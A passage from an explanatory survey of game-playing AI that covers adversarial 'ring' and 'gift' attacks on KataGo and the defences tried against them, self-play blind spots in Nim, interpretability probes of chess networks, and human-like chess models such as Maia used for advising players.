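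Two more of their definitions concern computing power. Training-compute robustness is the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computing per move than the program. A program wins half its games against an identical copy, so training an attacker that wins half can't require more computing than training the program did. Dividing the attacker's minimum by the computing used to train the program gives a ratio between 0 and 1. For the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the ratio was at most about 0.1, since the ring attacker took a tenth as much computing to train and won far more than half its games.

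Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program improves much more slowly against the attacker, it has a flaw that more search does not readily fix.

### Three defences

People avoid the mistake once they have seen it, so the obvious remedy is to train the program on examples of it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to launch 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, and its win rate rose to 92%. The retrained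 attacker used only a slight variation on the old ring, and the extra training took 8% of the computing used for the defence.

They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently relying on being able to take one back. A rule called superko forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so a group of the attacker's that had looked dead survives. The gift would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture were legal. KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids.

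For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers from all the earlier rounds.

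They then trained a new attacker that had never played the versions from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, and its training took less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, so more search did help in this case. But the attacker from the ninth round, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo that the arms race started from won 66% of its games against the hardened version.

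The last defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is alive, and that the test might fail for large groups. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every point can draw on every other point within one layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adapted ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

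The table gives the results for the main pairings that Tseng and colleagues list, including some by Wang and colleagues. The fourth column gives the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the computing used to train the program.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's training cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
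| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | original ring | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| same | original ring | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring examples | retrained ring | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring examples | gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| same | retrained ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| same | retrained ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring and gift examples | larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
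| same | larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth-round ring | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| same | ninth-round ring | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| same | new ring | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer program | adapted ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Of these results, the transformer one is the weakest evidence that an attack can succeed with little computing. The program trained for only 563 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with more than 41,000 for the May 2024 version of KataGo. The attacker used far more computing in total than the program did, and its adaptation alone took about 409 GPU-days. The result does show that a program without a convolutional network can have the same blind spot.

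Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that attackers who adapt still win. Engineers who patch robotaxi software after each incident must similarly ask whether the fix covers the next variation. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more efficient methods of finding attacks would let developers train against many more of them, perhaps enough to cover the whole family. Another suggestion is to let the program keep learning during use, which would address the complaint that it cannot adapt between games.

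### Why the networks misjudge rings

In the interview, Wu offers an explanation based on a rule of thumb. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonally next to it, and count it as false if the opponent holds at least two. This nearly always works, but a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that the rule counts as false. Such groups are rare in self-play, so a network probably learns the rule that suits ordinary groups and applies it to rings too.

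Wu has also suggested that KataGo counts liberties by a method that works for branching groups but fails for loops. A network that passes a running count from stone to stone might, for example, count some liberties twice in a loop and so rate the group as safer than it is. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that this is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group depends on liberties inside it.

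Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network by comparing its activity on a ring position and on a position where a single-stone difference broke the ring. The activity was similar for both up to layer 25, but differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Training on ring positions had altered the activity in those places. These findings help to locate the fault but do not explain how it arises.

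The transformer experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might avoid the problem. They now mainly suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent with a different style. If both sides wrongly evaluate rings as safe, neither attacks one, and training does not penalise the mistake. This explanation is plausible but unproved. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy, but they did not test it.

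Rarity in training can't fully explain these losses either. In the arms race, KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that was trying to capture rings, yet it still lost to an attack that used a new kind of ring. In each round, it learned to handle the rings it had met, but not others that look much the same to a person.

### A children's game that self-play learns badly

Self-play also leaves blind spots in Nim, a much simpler game. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained Nim agents by a method modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Mathematicians have known the best move in every Nim position since 1901, so researchers can check each of the agents' choices.

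A player can find the best move by writing each heap as a sum of different numbers chosen from 8, 4, 2 and 1. If each of these numbers appears an even number of times across the heaps, the player to move will lose against good play. Zhou and Riis's smallest game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The 3 is 2 + 1, the 5 is 4 + 1, the 7 is 4 + 2 + 1 and the 9 is 8 + 1, so 8 appears once, 4 twice, 2 twice and 1 five times. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every count even, so it is a winning move.

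The trained agent gave that opening move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap, it gave 97.4% to taking 8. It did not find the right move even after simulating more than 4 million lines of play. The network's accuracy at telling winning positions from losing ones fell from about 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing.

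Zhou and Riis use these results to distinguish champions from experts. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions, while an expert finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. KataGo is close to a champion in ordinary play, but the ring attack leads it into positions where it is far from expert. Zhou and Riis found a similar gap in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. It examined more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves that a conventional chess program would find almost at once.

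The Nim results are weak evidence that self-play causes the weaknesses in Go programs. Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments, and both suggested that the network caused the difficulty in Nim. In one, they kept self-play but replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. On the five-heap game, the table picked the best move about twice as often as the network. In the other, they kept the network but changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. The best strategy under these rules is to take one counter at a time, and the agent learned it within ten rounds of training.

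The network could not learn parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Changing one counter can reverse the right answer, so positions that look alike give little guidance. Go is easier in this respect because a partial view of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. The Nim agents were also small and far from superhuman. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) therefore presents the study as showing where self-play struggles, and states that it does not detract from the results in chess and Go.

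### KataGo since 2024

Wu says in the interview that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the number of liberties inside and outside, and in the other groups involved in the fight, and there are too many combinations to cover by example. The network can still misjudge a large enough ring with the right surroundings.

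In 2026 KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the 2026 networks have the same weakness. Their own transformer program did, which is some reason to suspect that the 2026 networks do too, although that program was much weaker and had trained for a tiny fraction of the time. A proper test would retrain the attacker against the new network first, because the old attacker's win rate also fell to 0% against the KataGo that later lost 92% of games to a retrained attacker.

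## What chess networks know, and whether players can learn it

Wang and colleagues traced KataGo's mistake about rings to one layer of its network but could not say what that layer computes. It is easier to look for meaning inside a chess network, because players have named many chess ideas and programmers have written formulas for them. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by self-play and beat top human players and the previous generation of chess programs. Researchers have searched its network for ideas that players would recognise and for new ones they could learn.

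### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

AlphaZero's network turns a position into a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. In between, the position passes through 20 layers, each of which represents it as 16,384 numbers, known as the layer's activity. A probe tries to work out a concept from those numbers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used a weighted sum, which is about the simplest probe there is:

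estimate of the concept = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

Each z is one number from the network's activity. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, without changing the network, so that the estimate comes close to the concept's true value. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. For a yes-or-no concept, a further step converts the sum into a probability.

Some of the true values came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores king safety, piece mobility and other features of a position separately. The researchers also programmed 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

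A probe can score well because a concept is easy to compute from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw board and on the activity of an untrained network. For many concepts, these control probes did poorly while the probes on the trained network did well, so self-play must have produced the computation for those concepts. Accuracy typically stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, accuracy rose through roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off.

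The team fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result from concept values alone. When its only inputs were the differences in the number of each type of piece, its weights roughly matched the piece values that beginners learn. King safety and mobility gained weight later in training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik put down to a better grasp of what the pieces are worth.

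A successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Probes could read Stockfish's imbalance score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from the early layers of AlphaZero's network but not from the last. The score also had almost no weight in the fitted formula for the result, so it apparently played no direct part in the evaluation. Even the fitted formula shows only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge of such methods.

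AlphaZero's internal representations also match human concepts only partly. Probes for Stockfish's threats score became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it improved further. The team could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers.

AlphaZero's preferences also vary between training runs, which matters to a player who wants to copy it. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many experts rate two of Black's replies, a knight move and a pawn move, as equally good. Two of four training runs gave the knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. A strong preference in one network is therefore weak evidence that the alternative is worse.

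### Shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Memorised openings become useless, but ideas such as control of the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used the game to test whether a network's concepts carry over from ordinary chess. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but drops close to amateur level in Chess960. The team trained probes on labelled positions from ordinary chess, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts, 40 for each of six concepts.

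Accuracy was lower on Chess960 positions than on ordinary ones for every concept and all three kinds of probe. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns), the best kind of probe correctly classified 84% of ordinary positions and 72% of Chess960 positions. For control of the centre, its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The drops range from about 1 to 12 percentage points across all the tests, which is smaller than the abstract's "10-20%" suggests.

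Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding. The probes alone are weak evidence for this. With 40 examples per concept, each figure could be several points off, and a probe may fail to transfer because the network encodes the same concept differently. The sharp drop in playing strength is better evidence that what the network learned does not generalise.

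They also found that accuracy was highest in the early layers, at 70 to 85%, and fell to 50 to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as "alien". A simpler explanation is that these layers mostly select a move, which no longer requires representing the concept separately. The concept of imbalance disappeared from AlphaZero's last layer in the same way.

### Looking ahead without search

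Chess programs normally look ahead by searching. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also does some looking ahead internally, before any search begins. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine or alter its activity one square at a time.

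Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle with one winning move, then on a slightly altered board where that move no longer wins. They copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first and measured how far the probability the network assigned to the winning move fell. A large fall means the network was using information stored at that square. In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was where the player's piece would land on the third move of the solution, after the opponent's reply. The team also found a component that passes information from this square back to the square of the first move.

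*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth-move square had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. Probes could detect the seventh move, but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it had represented both.

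Probes also found the opponent's replies in the network's activity, but patching those squares gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them. Cruz suggests that these replies may have an indirect influence that patching misses. The experiments show that information about future moves affects the network's choice of move, but not how the network works out those future moves.

### Solutions that the network discards

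Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked Leela's solutions through the network's layers. They fed the activations after each layer to the part of the network that selects moves, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

Stopping the network at a later layer generally produced better play. In a tournament between the versions, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,117 after layer 11 and 2,268 for the full network, which is the strength of a good amateur. Leela with search is far stronger. But in some puzzles a middle layer gave the winning move and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 46% of them the winning line ends in checkmate.

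In the forgotten puzzles, the network mostly replaced bold solutions with cautious moves. The solution included a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68%. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases this estimate was better for the player after the solution than after the move the network chose.

A middle layer could have found these moves by luck or through a crude preference for captures. To guard against this, the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network, on reaching each of the player's later moves in the solution, gave that move more than 50% probability. They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network still represented the future moves, and they influenced its output much as they did in solved puzzles, although the effects were smaller.

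The late layers increasingly favoured safe positions, so Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to counter this preference. This recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that the preference caused the errors. The researchers had selected positions where a bold move was right, so the result doesn't show that the altered network plays better overall.

The network is trained to match the moves that Leela's search settles on, and in almost all of these puzzles the search would put nearly all its weight on the solution. The training therefore does not call for caution in these positions, and the search can make up for the network's mistake. A probe could still mislead someone who wants to predict the network's move, since it could correctly read the winning move from a middle layer when the network is about to play something else.

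### A planning algorithm in Sokoban

Researchers have worked out much more of the algorithm in a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned to play by reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to plan. It is among the best agents of its type, but this compares it only with other programs, not with people.

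Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in the network's memory, which has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. They call 59 of them path channels. A high number on a square of a "down" channel means that a box reaching that square will be pushed down. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, the "down" channels are active on the first two squares of its path and the "right" channels on the next two.

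The network builds the plan in steps:

1. It activates path channels next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns when it cannot.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can develop.
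4. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. Rewriting the channels for box movement also redirected the player 86% of the time.

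The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, so long paths tended to fade before they were complete. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. In this single demonstration, understanding the mechanism helped an agent to generalise without further training. The account is incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, but they found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

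### Concepts that human games lack

All the probes described so far look for concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which amounts to a list of weights like a probe's.

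The first step uses AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play from a given position and others that it rates lower. The method looks for a direction in which the preferred line scores higher at every step. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, and that it was (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred line, but (1, 1) and then (2, 3) in a rejected line. The first number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, and the second never is, so a direction that uses only the first number separates the lines. The actual method compares thousands of numbers across several rejected lines, and it favours directions that use as few numbers as possible. It also looks for directions in which the rejected lines score higher, to find plans that work by preventing something.

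Many directions found in this way are useless or apply to a single position. The second step keeps a concept only if another network, the student, can learn it. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same best move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is tested on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

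The third step checks for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in the network's activity for each set. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. This filter removed another 27%. It tests only indirectly whether an idea is new to grandmasters, because it relies on how AlphaZero's network responds to a sample of human games, and a player might understand an idea that seldom comes up in such games.

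In one example, a grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a more advanced square, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king. White can later give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if Black had not moved the pawn.

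### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

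| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the spread of results across the 13 concepts implies at least 0.3. Even with the larger figure, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance.

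The cause of the gain is less clear. The study describes no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Puzzles varied in difficulty and there were only four per concept, so a few easier ones in the second set could account for much of the improvement. The players may also have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. A useful follow-up would teach half the players with AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and compare the two groups.

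The players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", which suggests that the ideas were unfamiliar, at least in these positions. But neither the players nor the researchers could say exactly what the positions that illustrate a given concept have in common.

### Explaining a move in words

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of description by teaching through examples. Language models can easily produce descriptions, and *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces a way to test how good they are. A model has to explain why Stockfish 18, currently the strongest chess program, prefers one move to another. Its explanation must be a motif, a feature that a short computer program can detect in a position, such as "the player to move has more pawns". A good motif should be present in positions that follow from the better move and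 absent from those that follow from the worse one, including positions the model has not seen.

A superficial motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" can pass that test, separating the two groups perfectly without explaining anything. The researchers therefore added near misses, positions that begin with the same good move but in which a later mistake loses the advantage. They tested each motif on eight good positions, eight bad ones and eight near misses, and its score was the lowest of the three success rates. A motif that correctly classifies seven of the good positions, six of the bad ones and two of the near misses scores 2/8, or 0.25.

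Eight language models had to explain 100 pairs of moves. All received lines of play from Stockfish, so they did not need to calculate. When the researchers simply asked for motifs, the models' average scores ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the most capable models in the test, scored lowest. Its motifs included the exact squares of the two queens.

The remedy, BinProp, has a model find general motifs before it explains any moves. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program checks how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. A material advantage, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program discards motifs that barely distinguish the two sets or largely duplicate a better one. After 100 rounds, BinProp explains a particular move with motifs that fit it well and whose frequency differs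 greatly between winning and losing positions. Scores rose for every model, to between 0.174 and 0.296, and Fable 5 went from last to first.

A motif that was true or false at random would average about 0.35, which is still more than any model scored with either method. The usual failure is probably that a motif holds in the near misses as well as in the good positions, because the boards are so similar. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how well a model explains chess.

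Fifteen titled players also compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev state that their score measures whether an idea generalises, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, so BinProp may give players useful advice without faithfully explaining how Stockfish chose its move.

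### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have learned from programs without any explanation of what happens inside the networks. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was on the fifth line from the edge, where players learn not to make that kind of move. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. David Silver of the AlphaGo team, quoted by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*, says that the later AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard sequences people play in the corners during self-play, then dropped some in favour of its own, which top players now study and use.

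Records of professional and amateur games fit this story. When researchers replayed three centuries of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, its choices matched the players' much more often from 2017, when such a program became public. Memorised openings alone could explain the closer match. But *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, describes earlier research on Go by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017 and then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

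Other things changed in Go during those years, so the most informative evidence comes from players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also have left less time for practice, which could explain part of the difference. Shin and colleagues also found that after the programs arrived, more novel play was associated with better moves, which suggests that players were doing more than copying.

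## Chess models built to play like people or alongside them

Strong chess engines rate each move on the assumption that near-perfect play will follow. A world champion can often work out how to continue after one of AlphaZero's strange moves, but most players cannot. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes players who adopt an engine's suggestion and then cannot follow it up.

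Suppose a club player is choosing between two moves. One sacrifices a knight for an attack. If the player then finds two difficult moves in a row, the chance of winning is 95%, but if the player misses either of them it is 15%. The other move is quiet. It gives a 70% chance with perfect play and 65% for this player, since nothing difficult follows. An engine recommends the sacrifice, because 95% is more than 70%. The club player finds each difficult move 60% of the time, and so finds both 36% of the time. The sacrifice is then worth

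0.36 × 95% + 0.64 × 15% ≈ 44%

which is 21 percentage points worse than the quiet move. A grandmaster who finds each difficult move 95% of the time would win about 87% of the time with the sacrifice and should play it. Good advice therefore requires a prediction of what this particular player will do next.

### Maia

The usual way to make a chess engine easier to beat is to limit how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes it play more like a weaker person. They counted how often engines chose the same move as the player in games from the chess site Lichess. Fifteen versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the versions that searched furthest generally predicted even weak players' moves best. Versions of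 Leela from different stages of its training matched at most 46% of moves, and each did about equally well on players of all ratings.

Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but it is trained to predict the move a person played. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Players rated 1100 are at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. Maia does not search, and adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search favours moves that work over moves that look natural.

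Maia matched 46% to 53% of human moves, and each version did best on players rated close to the band it was trained on. It also predicted blunders better than Leela did. No model can get close to 100%, since the same player may choose a different move when the same position comes up again.

Maia's nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions could change erratically with rating. The 1300 network might predict a good move, the 1400 network a blunder, and the 1500 network the good move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of test positions, compared with 1% for Maia.

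Maia-2 predicts human moves only slightly more accurately than Maia when both take the player's rating into account. Tang and colleagues report 53.3% accuracy for Maia-2 and 51.4% for the best single version of Maia, but only Maia-2 receives the player's rating. Choosing the best of the three Maia versions they tested for each of their three rating groups raises Maia's average to 52.4%, which cuts Maia-2's lead to under one percentage point. In a randomised experiment on Lichess, players asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia, which is weak evidence that one felt more human than the other.

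### More than the current position

Maia-2 takes only the current position as input, whereas people follow plans they made several moves earlier. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on whole games, represented as sequences of moves. It also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts that a player would think longer. Several versions of Allie, along with Maia, played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The version that searches in this way differed in strength from its opponents, who were rated from 1000 to 2600, by an average of only 49 rating points.

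*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also takes the seven previous positions as input and represents each square of the board separately. It predicts moves more accurately than Allie with fewer than a quarter of the parameters. The table shows how often each model's top choice matched the player's move on two sets of games.

| Model | Test by Tang and colleagues | Test by Zhang and colleagues |
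|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best version | 40.4% | – |
| Leela, best version | 44.5% | – |
| Maia, version suited to the player | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | – | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | – | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, beat Maia-2 here, perhaps because it was given the whole game. *Otter* (2026) supports this explanation. Its model scored 47.6% from the position alone and 55.2% with the move history and the clock. The second score is higher than Maia-2's published 53.3%, but the two models were not tested on the same games. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, claim a 25% improvement over Maia using strategies from a textbook. Their model covers only the openings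 of intermediate players, and the Maia tests leave out the first moves of each game, so the figures are not comparable.

Even Maia-3 predicts the best players' moves less well than it could, because it does not calculate (look ahead through possible moves). *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) scores Maia-3's 16 most likely moves with Stockfish and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities. Accuracy on fast games by players rated above 3000 rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. A finer measure of prediction error improved by less than 1% for players rated below 2800, 4% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and 22% for those above 3000. Most positions from players below 2800 had no Stockfish scores, so the small gain there doesn't show that those players calculate less. The rise in gains above 2800 is better evidence that calculation matters more among the strongest players.

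*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how human a model's play is. Suppose 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another. A model that always plays the first move matches 60% of them, while a model that varies its moves exactly as people do matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, even though it imitates them better.

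### Engines that play with a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues used Maia as the weaker partner in two team formats. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak player makes it, and the two may not consult each other. In hand and brain, which people also play, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move with a piece of that type. The opposing team was always Leela with the same version of Maia, trained on 1100-rated players.

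The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- The tree agent is Maia with search added, so it plans around the moves that Maia would make.
- The expector considers who might make the next two moves, predicts what each would play, and picks the option with the best average chance of winning according to Leela. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
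- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The scores below count a draw as half a win. The attuned agent has a separate version for each format, so it has two results in ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
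| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela as team players, though Leela easily beats them in ordinary chess. The last row shows that not every weaker agent makes a good partner. Hamade and colleagues suggest that an engine's moves are interpretable, in a practical sense, if a weaker player can follow them up effectively.

However, much of the advantage came from exploiting the other team's weak player. A version of the expector that only set traps for the opponents scored 62.5% in the tag-team format, while one that only tried to help its partner scored 57%. The second figure is more relevant to building an engine that works well with a partner.

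The agents also depended on the partner they were built for. The expector's score fell from 66.5% to 44% when a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength replaced Maia as the weak player, because Stockfish made different kinds of mistakes. No people played in these experiments, so the results show that the agents are compatible with Maia, but are only indirect evidence that they are compatible with the players Maia imitates.

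### Choosing when to advise a player

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, did test advice on people. They trained a network on 256 million Lichess positions to predict both the move that a player of a given rating will make and the result if the game continues at that level. Their program recommends the move with the best predicted result for that player. To decide when to step in, it calculates

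gain = player's expected score after the advised move − player's expected score without advice

If the club player in the earlier example would score 55% without help, recommending the quiet move gains 10 percentage points and recommending the sacrifice loses 11. If the program can give advice only once, the ideal moment is when the gain is largest. But it can't know during a game whether a better moment will come, so when it can advise repeatedly, it intervenes whenever the gain passes a threshold.

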